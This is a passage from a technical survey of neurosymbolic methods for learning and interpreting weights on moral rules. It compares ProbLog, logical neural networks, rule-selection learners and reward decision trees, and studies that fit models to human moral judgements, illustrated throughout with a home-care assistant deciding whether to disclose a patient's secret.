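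A home-care program could give "Harm → Tell" a probability of 0.8 and "Consent → Tell" a probability of 0.5. If both conditions hold, the probability of telling is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Adding another rule that concludes Tell can only raise this probability, so the promise has to enter as a block. Suppose an unreleased promise blocks disclosure with a probability of 0.6, and consent no longer counts as a reason in itself. The probability of telling a dangerous secret is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 under the promise and 0.8 once the promise is released.

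An undercutter is therefore easy to write in ProbLog, but weighing competing reasons is harder. While the promise remains unreleased, the probability of telling cannot exceed 0.4, however serious the harm. A designer who wants very serious danger to override the promise has to write a separate rule. ProbLog also treats "not Consent" as true whenever the program cannot derive Consent. This suits a confidentiality standard that requires clear consent, but it is riskier for Harm, because the program treats unrecorded danger as absent.

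To compute gradients, ProbLog carries each probability through the calculation together with its derivative. Adding two such pairs adds both parts, and multiplying them follows the product rule:

(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (ab, a′b + ab′).

In the alarm example, the derivative of the final probability is 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. After each training step, the system clips any number outside the range from 0 to 1.

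DeepProbLog, the extension that Manhaeve and colleagues introduce, lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's outputs and θ is one of its parameters, the chain rule gives

dLoss/dθ = dLoss/dP · ( dP/dp₁ · dp₁/dθ + dP/dp₂ · dp₂/dθ + … ).

The logic program provides the middle terms, dP/dp₁ and so on, and the network provides the rest. An extractor can therefore learn from verdicts alone. In the main demonstration, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sums. Similarly, a home-care extractor could learn a predicate that takes the place of Harm in the rules from judgements of "tell" and "keep silent", without anyone labelling which patients were in danger.

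Manhaeve and colleagues also give an example where some of the sums are random, and the program learns the proportion of random labels as one more probability. A designer could model careless raters the same way, so that their errors don't distort the moral rules.

A ProbLog rule with a probability of 0.8 produces its conclusion with that probability when its condition holds, independently of the other rules. The number doesn't show why the probability is below 1. One rater in five may reject the rule, or one dangerous secret in five may have some feature that the vocabulary lacks. The number also doesn't measure importance the way a Markov logic weight does, since a block can still override a rule with a probability of 1.

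### Weights inside AND and OR

Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic give a whole rule one weight. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, object that such systems treat a rule as an indivisible unit and represent nothing of its internal structure. A logical neural network has one neuron for each predicate and each connective, with weights on the connections between them. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the formulas are

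AND = f( β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂) − … )

OR = f( 1 − β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ),

where β is an adjustable bias and, in the simplest version, f cuts off results below 0 or above 1. "Not x" is still 1 − x.

An AND with a bias of 1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and inputs of 1 and 0.4 has the value 1 − 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the home-care model, this could be the condition "Promise and not Consent" when the promise is certain and the extractor gives Consent a soft truth value of 0.6. If both weights were 1, the value would be 0.4, so the smaller weight reduces the effect of consent. Raising the bias to 1.2 with the original weights would give 0.9, so the weights can't be interpreted without the bias.

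If the patient has fully consented, "not Consent" is 0 but the softened AND still returns 0.5, so the promise keeps half its force despite a complete release. With a bias of 1, an undercutter cancels the reason here only if its weight is at least 1, whereas any positive weight is enough in the model of Alcaraz and colleagues.

*Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) lists the constraints that keep such gates logical. An AND gate must output false if any input is false, and true if all inputs are true. The gate in the worked case breaks the first constraint because it outputs 0.5 when its second input is false. But a gate that met this constraint for every input could never learn to ignore one, and learning which inputs to ignore is one of the method's attractions. In Graf and Emami's example, a gate that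 starts as "cold and rainy" learns from data on cold days, some rainy and some dry, that "cold" is enough. They describe the general trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

Between the cut-offs, the gradient of an AND with respect to weight w₁ is −(1 − x₁). In the worked case, that is 0 for the promise and −0.6 for "not Consent". A fully true condition provides no information about its weight, so training cannot learn the weight on Promise inside an AND if every case in the dataset involves a promise. For an OR, the gradient is x₁, so a fully false condition provides no information about its weight. Beyond the cut-offs, the gradient is zero for every weight, though Riegel and colleagues also consider smoother choices of f.

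Logical neural networks also keep a lower and an upper bound on each truth value. If nobody knows whether the patient consented, the bounds on Consent are 0 and 1, and the network can output "unknown" where ProbLog would default to "no". A lower bound above the upper one indicates a contradiction, which happens when Harm → Tell and Promise → Keep silent are both fully true and both conditions hold. Training reduces a measure of contradiction, which makes sense when the conflict comes from bad data. But two sound duties can conflict without any error in the data, so the designer has to decide how the network should resolve such conflicts before training adjusts the weights to reduce them.

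An auditor can read a condition's weight in an AND gate as the most that the rule's value can fall, with the given bias, when that condition fails completely. This reading applies only within one gate, so weights of 0.5 on Harm in one rule and 0.8 on Promise in another do not show which consideration counts for more.

### Weights that choose among candidate rules

All the methods so far adjust numbers on rules that people have written. Differentiable inductive logic programming, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2018, starts with a list of candidate rules and learns which to use. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, apply the approach to game-playing agents in a system called NUDGE. The designer sets the number of rules in the final program. Each place in the program has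 one weight for every candidate, and a softmax turns these weights into shares that add up to one:

share of rule j = e^(w_j) / ( e^(w₁) + e^(w₂) + … ).

NUDGE starts with soft truth values from its perception module. It applies the candidate rules in proportion to their shares for a fixed number of steps, then converts the resulting values for each action into probabilities.

Suppose the home-care program has a place for a rule about silence, and the candidates are "Promise", "Promise and not Consent" and "Promise and not Harm". Weights of 2, 1 and 0 give them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The 0.67 measures how far training has settled on "Promise" over the other two candidates, not how strong the promise is. If the designer added a duplicate of "Promise" with the same weight, each copy would have a share of 0.40, although the model's behaviour would barely change.

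If a place outputs the share-weighted average of its candidates' conclusions, the gradient for w_j is rule j's share times the difference between its conclusion and that average. Candidates that do better than average gain share. But the gradient shrinks with the share, so a good rule that falls to a very small share early in training recovers slowly, if at all.

The quality of the candidate list matters a great deal. Rule templates can generate the list automatically, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of entities and relations. NUDGE instead starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose choices most resemble those of a trained neural network. This saves time in games, but for moral rules it would bring back part of the problem that the symbolic approach was meant to solve. If the network's choices don't depend on consent, for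 example, the search is unlikely to keep a rule that mentions it.

*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) gives the designer finer control by adding to ordinary logic a choice operator, written with square brackets, that selects one formula from a list. The designer can write "[Promise, Promise and not Consent] → Keep silent", and training on the data selects the condition. Writing "[rule, true]" allows training to drop the rule, since "true" imposes no requirement. A sigmoid function gives each option a weight between 0 and 1, and the calculation ensures that exactly one option's weight is above 0.5.

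This lets a hospital fix the rules its policy dictates and leave the rest open. Bizzaro and Daniele tested several combinations of fixed and open rules on an artificial wildfire task with three correct rules and 12 plausible but wrong variants. The system performed better when it was given more correct knowledge. Where it had rules to choose, it outperformed a version of differentiable inductive logic programming that the researchers had adapted to the same task.

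In both systems, a share of 0.95 or a selected option shows only that training favored a rule over the other listed candidates. It does not show how much the rule counts relative to rules outside the list, or whether the list omitted a better rule. An auditor's claim about the rule is therefore accurate only with the qualifier "among the candidates listed".

### Rules that act only during training

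Logic Tensor Networks can look like another member of this group, because they also combine written rules with soft truth values. But their rules enter the training loss. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, describe the general pattern as

total loss = prediction loss + λ × logical loss,

where the logical loss grows as the network's outputs violate the rules, and λ sets how much the violations matter. Gradients flow through the logical loss into the neural network's parameters. The rules themselves need no learned weights, and λ is a setting that the developers choose.

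After training, a home-care network of this kind could decide cases without using its rules. The auditor can say that the developers penalised breaches of "Promise and not Consent → Keep silent" during training, but the results of Flinkow and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the network follows the rule. They trained image classifiers with logical penalties, then used a formal verifier to check whether the rules held. One rule required that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged. On handwritten digits, networks trained with the standard soft logics passed the check for none of the test images, and those trained with the paper's new logic passed for 46 per cent. On a rule about confusing clothing with footwear, networks trained with the new logic reached 97 per cent, and those trained with an earlier logic designed for deep learning reached 31 per cent.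 The training method would not make a rule about promises any more binding than these rules about images.

### Turning soft rules into crisp ones

An ethics committee cannot easily adopt a rule with a share of 0.67. Several learners therefore finish by converting their soft rules into crisp ones, in which a condition is either present or absent. This can change decisions, and the conversion method determines how much.

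Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, use annealing followed by thresholding. Their model has a layer of AND nodes that feeds a layer of OR nodes. Inputs run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

y = tanh( w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β ), with β = δ · ( largest |w| − sum of all |w| ).

A node behaves like an AND when δ is 1 and like an OR when δ is −1. In an AND node with weights of 2 and 1, β is −1 when δ is 1, so a true first input and a false second one give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which counts as false. When δ is only 0.1, β is −0.1 and the same inputs give 0.9 before the tanh, which counts as true, so the node works more like a weighted vote. Baugh and colleagues increase the size of δ from 0.1 to 1 during training, because a model that starts with strict logic may fail to learn any rules.

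After training, they remove connections that make little difference and replace each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6, depending on its sign and whether it exceeds a threshold. A weight of 6 means that the condition must be true, −6 that it must be false, and 0 that it is not part of the rule. Replacing the weights makes a rule readable by giving its remaining conditions equal weight, so it can change a decision that depended on unequal weights.

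In a corridor game with a definite best strategy, 26 of 32 training runs learned to finish, and 25 of those 26 converted into crisp programs that reached the end in the fewest possible steps. Blackjack was harder, and conversion raised the share of situations in which the model's preferred move differed from a reference strategy from 20.0 to 27.9 per cent. In the corridor game, Baugh and colleagues also rewrote a few lines of an extracted program to suit a changed goal and loaded it back into the network, which then completed the new task without retraining. A committee could amend a rule in the same way.

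In the Blackjack model, only the AND layer is crisp, and real-valued weights combine its results into action probabilities. This mixed form is a better model for moral weighing than a fully crisp program because "Promise and not Consent" can be a strict condition while its weight against Harm remains a number. Full crispness would remove the difference between a close call and an easy one. In the log-linear model, weights of 1.2 for Harm and 1 for Promise give telling a probability of 0.55, and weights of 5 and 1 give 0.98, whereas a crisp rule would output "tell" in both cases.

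The Logic of Hypotheses avoids conversion losses by using Gödel logic, a soft logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. Bizzaro and Daniele cite a theorem that rounding every input at 0.5 and then applying ordinary logic gives the same result as applying Gödel logic first and rounding at the end. Logic based on multiplication lacks this property. For example, if an option has a weight of 0.6 and its formula has a truth value of 0.7, the product is 0.42, which rounds to false. Rounding the two numbers first makes both true, so the result is true. Gödel logic takes the smaller number, 0.6, which also rounds to true.

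The guarantee makes training harder. When "and" returns the smaller value, only that input receives a gradient, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, so learning can stall. Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to the weights at each training step so that the system tries different options. They compared their system with others on 12 tables of ordinary data and on a version of tic-tac-toe with pictures of digits as the marks. The table below lists their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases and have a maximum of 1, alongside the Blackjack result of Baugh and colleagues.

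| Learner | Test | Soft version | Crisp version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural DNF-MT | Blackjack, win rate | 42.17% | 40.79% |
| Multi-layer logical perceptron | 12 data tables, mean F1 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Logic of Hypotheses | 12 data tables, mean F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Differentiable logic network | Picture tic-tac-toe, F1 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, best version | Picture tic-tac-toe, F1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

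A good soft score can be a poor guide to the crisp rules behind it, as the differentiable logic network shows. The Logic of Hypotheses' score rose slightly in tic-tac-toe, probably because the test of its crisp formulas no longer depended on recognising the pictures. In four of 30 runs, the system found the exact winning conditions. On the data tables, the crisp rules scored about four points lower on average than an ordinary neural network, which scored 0.89 but has no readable rules.

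A third method pushes the weights towards whole numbers during training. Leandro (2026) calls this crystallisation in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*. A neuron that adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the result to between 0 and 1, computes an exact logical connective when its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias has the right whole-number value. For example, weights of 1 on Promise and −1 on Consent, with a bias of 0, compute "Promise and not Consent".

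Leandro compared three ways of making weights crystallise into whole numbers, running each ten times on each of six datasets. The first computes with rounded weights but updates unrounded copies, and its weights crystallised in every run. The second adds a penalty that is zero only when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Its weights also crystallised in every run, but on five of the six datasets it gave every case the same answer. The third uses a second-order optimiser in a network with shortcut connections, and its weights crystallised in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another.

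The accuracy figures warrant caution. On a puzzle about robots, one run of the optimiser found a formula that was 97.2 per cent accurate, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", but the average over ten runs was 71.4 per cent. The inputs were yes-or-no facts about particular shapes and colours, and the printed formula doesn't specify which ones, so a reader could not apply it. On heart disease, Leandro presents a five-variable formula from the penalty method with 85 per cent accuracy. That method's ten-run average is 60.0 per cent with no spread, so the formula cannot have come from those ten runs. On a mushroom dataset all three methods averaged 66 or 67 per cent, whereas the Logic of Hypotheses achieved an F1 score that rounds to 1.00 on mushroom data prepared differently. Leandro gives no accuracy for the same networks before and after rounding, so the accuracy lost to crystallisation itself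 is unknown.

### Matching the learner to the question

A committee that wants to know how much danger counts against a promise needs weights on a common scale. Markov logic provides these in log-odds and allows consent to be written as an exception. Probabilistic soft logic provides relative penalties for breaking rules. The mixed form of Neural DNF-MT also keeps comparable weights at its final stage, and it can learn conditions that nobody wrote down, though someone then has to judge whether they make moral sense. ProbLog suits a standard that people can state as how often a rule should take effect. If the doubt is about which exceptions belong in a rule, the choice operator is more useful than any weight. A project can use more than one of these methods, for instance by selecting the exceptions first and then fitting log-linear weights to the remaining rules.

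| Family | What a learned number means | Can it express exceptions? | Must people write the rules first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic | Change in log-odds for each instance of a rule | Yes, with "and not" in the condition | Yes |
| Probabilistic soft logic | Cost of breaking a rule, relative to other rules | Yes, with "and not" in the condition | Yes |
| ProbLog and DeepProbLog | Probability that a fact holds or a rule takes effect | Yes; "not" means that the program cannot derive it | Usually |
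| Logical neural networks | Influence of one input within one AND or OR | Yes, but a small weight cancels only in part | Yes, or a template with spare conditions |
| Differentiable inductive logic programming | Share of one place in the program | Only if a candidate rule contains them | No, but the candidate list sets the limits |
| Logic of Hypotheses | Which of the listed options training selected | Yes, in fixed rules or listed options | As much or as little as the designer chooses |
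| Neural DNF-MT | Influence of a condition on a rule, or of a rule on an action | Yes, through negative weights | No |
| Crystallised Łukasiewicz networks | Condition present (1), negated (−1) or absent (0) | Yes, through weights of −1 | No |
| Logic Tensor Networks | No learned rule weight is needed; λ is a training setting | Yes, in the written formulas | Yes |

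## Fitting the weights to human judgements

After choosing the home-care model's predicates, rules and learner, the designer still has to set the weights. The designer collects human judgements of cases, uses an extractor to decide which predicates hold in each case, and fits the weights to the judgements. The designer then tests how well the model predicts judgements it was not fitted to, and compares the result with that of an opaque model trained on the same data to see how much less accurate the readable model is, if at all.

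### The home-care model with numbers

Suppose the hospital puts four cases to 100 people and asks each time whether the assistant should tell the doctor.

| What is true in the case | People who say "tell" |
|---|---|
| Harm only | 88 |
| Promise only | 27 |
| Harm and Promise | 73 |
| Consent only | 62 |

Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero, so the log-linear model predicts 50 "tell" answers in every case. Each weight again moves with the gap between observed and predicted answers, here added up over the cases where its predicate is true. For Harm the gap is 38 + 23 = 61 answers, so w_H rises quickly. For Consent it is 12. For Promise it is zero, because the observed answers fall 23 short of the prediction in the promise-only case and exceed it by 23 in the case with both harm and a promise, so the weight on Promise doesn't move in the first step. It starts to move once w_H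 is large enough to account for more of the "tell" answers in the case with both, which then no longer cancels the promise-only case.

The gaps close when the weights reach about 2, 1 and 0.5:

P(Tell) = σ( 2·Harm − 1·Promise + 0.5·Consent ).

The formula now reproduces all four figures in the table. The weight of 2 on Harm multiplies the odds of telling by 7.4 in every case, but its effect in percentage points varies. Harm adds 38 points when nothing else is at stake (from 50% to 88%) and 46 points when the assistant has made a promise (from 27% to 73%).

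If only 50 people had said "tell" when there was both harm and a promise, the best-fitting weights would have been about 1.54 for Harm and 1.31 for Promise. Those weights would look just as sensible in a list, but the model would predict 82, 21 and 56 "tell" answers where people gave 88, 27 and 50. A designer who compared predictions with answers case by case would see that a simple sum does not describe how these people judge.

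The formula has no constant term, so it gives a 50 per cent chance of telling the doctor even when none of its features apply, as with a dull weekend. Most fits include a constant to set this baseline. Also, nobody judged a case with both Promise and Consent. The formula gives 38 per cent for such a case, but the figure would be 62 per cent if consent cancelled the promise and kept its own weight of 0.5. Before it settles on a formula, the hospital should address the missing constant and ask people to judge a case with both features.

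A designer who has used a more elaborate learner can still fit the final weights this way. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports an experiment on general tabular data that kept the rules found by four published learners and refitted only the weights by logistic regression. Average F1, on a scale to 100, rose by 4.35, 3.11 and 0.76 points for three of the learners. The fourth gained 1.60 points, which was not statistically significant. Refitting takes little compute and puts the weights on the log-odds scale, which an auditor can read.

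In the same experiment, a reference model that fitted weights to rules nobody had searched for scored 72.24, above all four learners before refitting (57.89 to 67.00) and after (59.49 to 71.34). A weighted sum can evidently predict well from rules that mean very little. At equal size, though, the learned rules beat random ones by 5 to 14 points, so searching for good rules helps when the list has to be short enough to read.

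### Readable and opaque models on the same choices

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, directly compared readable and opaque models of moral choices. They used two studies in which people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Fifteen participants saw each patient's number of dependants, expected years of life gained, daily drinks and past crimes. Another 40 saw a different list, which included years on the waiting list and obesity. The features were already numbers, so the models needed no extractor. Because people's moral judgements differ so much, the researchers fitted each model to one person at a time, training it on 70 per cent of that person's choices and testing it on the rest.

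Their own model first learns an "editing rule" for each feature, which converts the raw number into a contribution to the patient's score. For example, one person may treat two dependants as twice as important as one, while another may care only whether there are any. The model then adds the contributions and applies the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Model | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study |
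|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The opaque models, the neural network and the random forest, had no advantage. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable weights, but each model was fitted to only one person's judgements, and having so little data favours simple models. A neural network trained on many thousands of pooled judgements might do better.

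The readable models are similarly accurate but differ in what they reveal about a person's judgements. For one participant, the two-stage model was right 78 per cent of the time and logistic regression 76 per cent. Both showed that dependants and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. Only the two-stage model also showed that the first dependant counted for far more than the second, and that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependants. Cousins and colleagues also tested the models on a simulated decision-maker whose rules they had written, with thresholds such as "more than six years on the waiting list". The two-stage model recovered the thresholds and scored 76 per cent, while logistic regression fitted straight lines across them and scored 74 per cent.

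A correct account of someone's reasoning and a wrong one can therefore differ by only two points in accuracy. The predicate Harm in the home-care model contains the same kind of threshold, since somebody has to decide how much risk counts as serious. If the extractor can estimate the risk as a number, the designer can learn the threshold from people's judgements and show it to the committee, instead of leaving it hidden in the extractor.

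### Language models as extractors

The home-care assistant has to work from conversation. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tested the full process of turning text into a moral judgement on 148 short scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule. In one, someone about to be sick jumps the queue for a bathroom. In another, a stranger pays a man to smash his neighbour's windows. In a third, a child fleeing a bee cannonballs into a pool at a camp that has banned cannonballing to keep the art in a tent beside the pool dry. Many people judged each scenario, so the models had to predict what share of them would find the act acceptable.

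OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as the extractor. In one version it also chose the features. It read all the scenarios about a rule, listed the facts that mattered, picked a format for each (yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or a plain number) and filled in the values one scenario at a time. In another version the features came from earlier psychological studies, for example whether the art would get ruined and how badly the child needed to jump. Both versions learned the weights by linear regression. A third passed GPT-4's values to existing psychological models where there were any. For Hank's case the model is

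P(acceptable) = σ( γ·(offer − β·damage) ),

where the offer is what the stranger pays, the damage is what repairs would cost, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts. The weight β is an exchange rate. If it were 2, opinion would divide evenly over $500 of damage when the stranger paid $1,000. Few rule weights are so easy to explain to a committee.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy (%) | Average error in predicted share |
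|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and extracts features; regression | 83.6 | 83.3 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 extracts psychologists' features; regression | 84.3 | 84.1 | 0.10 |
| People supply the features; psychological model | 88.3 | 88.1 | 0.08 |

These scores come from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how today's models would compare, either as judges or as extractors. The hybrid led by only 1.2 points in F1, while GPT-4's own score moved by about four points when the researchers reworded the prompt. On plain accuracy, GPT-4 alone was marginally ahead.

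The large difference is in the last column, where the hybrids came much closer to the actual share of people who approved. They could therefore distinguish an act that divides opinion from one that nearly everybody accepts. Some of that advantage may come from the data rather than the method, because the researchers fitted the regressions to human judgements from these studies, while GPT-4 on its own had none to learn from. They also don't mention any held-out scenarios in their account of the regression step, and a model scored on its own training cases will look more accurate than it is.

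Some evidence suggests that the fitted weights themselves helped. When a prompt based on theories of moral reasoning led GPT-4 through a chain of considerations before it answered, its F1 fell to 67.0. GPT-4 could evidently find useful considerations, but a regression combined them more like people do than GPT-4 did.

Features supplied by people raised F1 by another four points, or about five or six scenarios. Kwon and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's estimates were too accurate. People often overestimated the cost of repairing the damage Hank did, and GPT-4 did not. Since people judge by what they believe, correct costs predict their judgements less well.

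This affects how an auditor should read a weight, because a weight can reflect people's factual errors as well as their values. Suppose people believe every repair costs twice its real price, and they weigh a dollar of believed damage the same as a dollar of payment. Fitting a model to real prices will give a β of 2, and a reader will conclude that these people care twice as much about property as they do. Similarly, if the hospital's raters exaggerate the danger of skipping heart medicine and the extractor estimates it correctly, the weight on Harm will combine how much they value the patient's safety with how much they overestimate the danger.

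Kwon and colleagues also tried a case where no rule exists yet. A fisher wants to use a powerful new hook, which does no damage unless many others use it too. The psychological model estimates what would happen if everybody who wanted the hook used it, and rates the act as less acceptable the worse that outcome is. The model's average error was 0.13 with features from GPT-4 and 0.06 with features from people. GPT-4 alone had an error of 0.44, and its answers did not depend on how many people wanted the hook.

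### Weights that sort cases into contexts

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, collected new human judgements for a system called COMETH. They wrote 300 scenarios by placing each of six acts, such as euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest, in 50 settings. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, each judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 answers. For a scenario in which a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, the published shares correspond to ten answers of "support", four of "neutral" and three of "blame". Where answers are more evenly split, another 17 people could easily produce a different majority.

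For each act, COMETH first groups scenarios by how people judged them. A scenario joins an existing group if its distribution of answers is close enough to the group's, and otherwise starts a new one. A language model then lists neutral features that distinguish the groups, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. Finally, a gradient-based optimiser fits a weight for each feature to predict which group a scenario belongs to. The system's verdict is the most common answer in the predicted group.

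A weight in COMETH therefore measures how much a feature helps to place a scenario in a group, not how much it counts for or against the act. The farmer's scenario scores 1.02 for the first group, 0.74 for the fourth and less for the other three. These scores convert to probabilities of 38 per cent for the first group and 28 per cent for the fourth. The verdict is just "support", so an auditor might miss how uncertain the choice of group was.

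Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority human answer in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent for language models prompted directly. Those models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B, all open models far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Guessing among the three permitted answers would score 33 per cent, so 30 per cent is too low to be a useful baseline. Llama often failed to give a permitted answer. Qwen kept to the permitted answers and averaged about 44 to 46 per cent, so COMETH's average lead over the most dependable baseline is nearer 15 points than 30.

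The test behind the 60 per cent raises another doubt. The researchers held back two scenarios at a time to test the weights, but by their description, they had already done the grouping and chosen the features using human judgements of all the scenarios, including those later held back.

In a separate test, Morlat and colleagues used several kinds of model to classify 50 scenarios about stealing, giving each model the same features. Their own model classified 82 per cent correctly, compared with 54 per cent for a support vector machine, 46 per cent for logistic regression and 40 per cent for a random forest. Here too, the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones. But a 36-point lead over logistic regression, on the same features and only 50 scenarios, is large enough to need replication before anyone relies on it.

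### Decision trees as reward models

Regression can only weigh features that somebody has named. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let the learner find its own conditions and keep them in a readable form. Each branching point in their tree takes the raw input x and sends it left with probability σ(β·(w·x + b)), and each leaf holds a reward. The soft reward adds up the leaves:

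reward(x) = Σ (probability of reaching the leaf) × (reward at the leaf).

Suppose the first branching point sends a case left with probability 0.9, and the left leaf holds a reward of 1 and the right leaf a reward of 0. The soft tree returns the weighted average, 0.9, while a hard version picks the most likely leaf and returns 1. The soft version is smooth, so gradient descent can train it with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a neural reward model. Each path through the tree works like a soft "and" of conditions, so the method is closely related to differentiable logic. However, the designer writes no rules, and the tests involved games rather than moral judgements.

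One of these was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The researchers programmed an artificial judge to favour keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far. The hard tree was excellent by the usual test, as agents trained on its reward got a perfect 200 points, while agents trained on a neural reward model averaged 156.

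However, the tree had only three branching points, which depended mostly on the angle of the pole, and none of them captured the limit on the cart's position. When the researchers started the cart at the edge of the permitted range, agents trained on the hard tree averaged 8 points and those trained on the neural model 21, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172. Both reward models had missed half of what the judge wanted, but the researchers could see this before training an agent only in the tree. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment". They knew which condition to look for, though, and an auditor of a moral model may not.

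Trees also become harder to read as the task grows. Kalra and Brown used a tree with 15 branching points for a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Agents trained on its soft reward achieved 97.3 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 97.7 per cent for a neural network, but the researchers found it hard to work out how the tree reached its decisions. The hard version, whose rewards come from a single traceable path, reached 92.9 per cent. On the video game Beam Rider, the tree without an added training penalty scored 237 in its soft form and 189 in its hard form, compared with 323 for a neural reward model. The tree did reveal a mistake, as it seemed to treat the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy as bad, probably because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life.

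### Rules learned from what experts do

Designers can also learn rules from behaviour, without asking anyone for a verdict. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, infer rules from expert driving in a traffic simulation using inductive logic programming, the symbolic search that GenEth also uses. A neural network then learns to drive, with a penalty for each action that breaks a rule. The system weights the rules by the order in which it learned them, so a later exception can override an earlier rule.

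In home care, such a system might watch nurses and learn never to reveal what they have promised to keep secret. Later it might see a nurse report a dangerous secret and learn an exception with a greater weight. This handles exceptions well, but the larger weight only means that the rule came later, not that it matters more or that more people accept it. If the last nurse the system watched was careless, her example could override those of the careful nurses before her.

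The December 2025 doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* describes a later version in which users can resolve conflicts between rules and supply counter-examples. A user could catch the case of the careless nurse this way, but only if someone is checking. Deane tested this version on the game Pacman as well as on traffic, and ran a user study.

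Demonstrations of good behaviour also leave gaps in the data. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) includes an experiment with drivers who always obey the rules at a pedestrian crossing. An ordinary classifier trained on their driving never flagged a car that entered the crossing on a green light with a pedestrian still on it, because none of the drivers had done so. The paper's learner combined the demonstrations with one expert-written rule, and could then assess situations that the demonstrations never contained.

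That learner does use differentiable logic. It treats an act as obligatory if it happens in every permitted next step, and gradient descent learns which steps are permitted. The researchers had to require at least one permitted step in every situation, because otherwise everything would count as obligatory wherever nothing was permitted. Records of conscientious nurses will contain few or no wrongful disclosures, so the hospital will need written rules or invented cases to cover them in the home-care model.

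### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a full differentiable logic learner to human judgements of whether acts are right or wrong. The nearest work concerns moral language. In *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning*, Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021) used 1,599 tweets by US politicians, each labelled with one of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty. Paid annotators marked who in each tweet was causing harm, who needed care, and so on. The researchers wrote logical rules connecting the politician's party, the topic, the people mentioned and their moral roles.

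They fitted the rules in two ways. Probabilistic soft logic learned one weight for each rule, starting from a neural network's output for the tweet. A system called DRaiL used neural networks to compute the weights instead. In identifying the moral concern, the best purely neural classifier had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 69.0 for probabilistic soft logic and 72.3 for DRaiL. Probabilistic soft logic therefore beat the opaque classifier with weights that people can read, while DRaiL scored higher still but had no single readable weight for each rule.

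Most of DRaiL's gain from constraints came from one with no learned weight, which required the roles in a tweet to match the tweet's moral concern. Adding it to the basic rules raised the weighted F1 score from 69.2 to 74.4. A constraint with a learned weight, which encouraged different people in a tweet to have different roles, raised the score only to 69.4. As in the synthetic tests by Alcaraz and colleagues, much of the performance came from structure that people had written.

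*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) also combines logical and neural methods to classify moral language, but a language model wrote the sentences it classifies, and each sentence took its label from the examples in the prompt. The logical part agreed with that label in only about 30 per cent of cases. Without human judgements of the sentences, we cannot tell whether the logic or the labels were wrong.

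| Work | What the system learned from | How it learned | Differentiable logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Human judgements of rule-breaking | Linear regression and psychological models | No |
| Morlat and colleagues | Human blame, neutrality or support | Clustering, then fitted feature weights | No |
| Cousins and colleagues | Human choices between patients | Additive model with learned editing rules | No |
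| Kalra and Brown | Preferences about behaviour in games | Soft decision tree | A close relative |
| Deane and Ray | Expert driving | Symbolic induction, with a neural network for driving | No |
| *Differentiable Modal Logic* | Obedient driving and one written rule | Gradient descent on permitted steps | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues | Human labels for moral language | Weighted logical rules | Yes |

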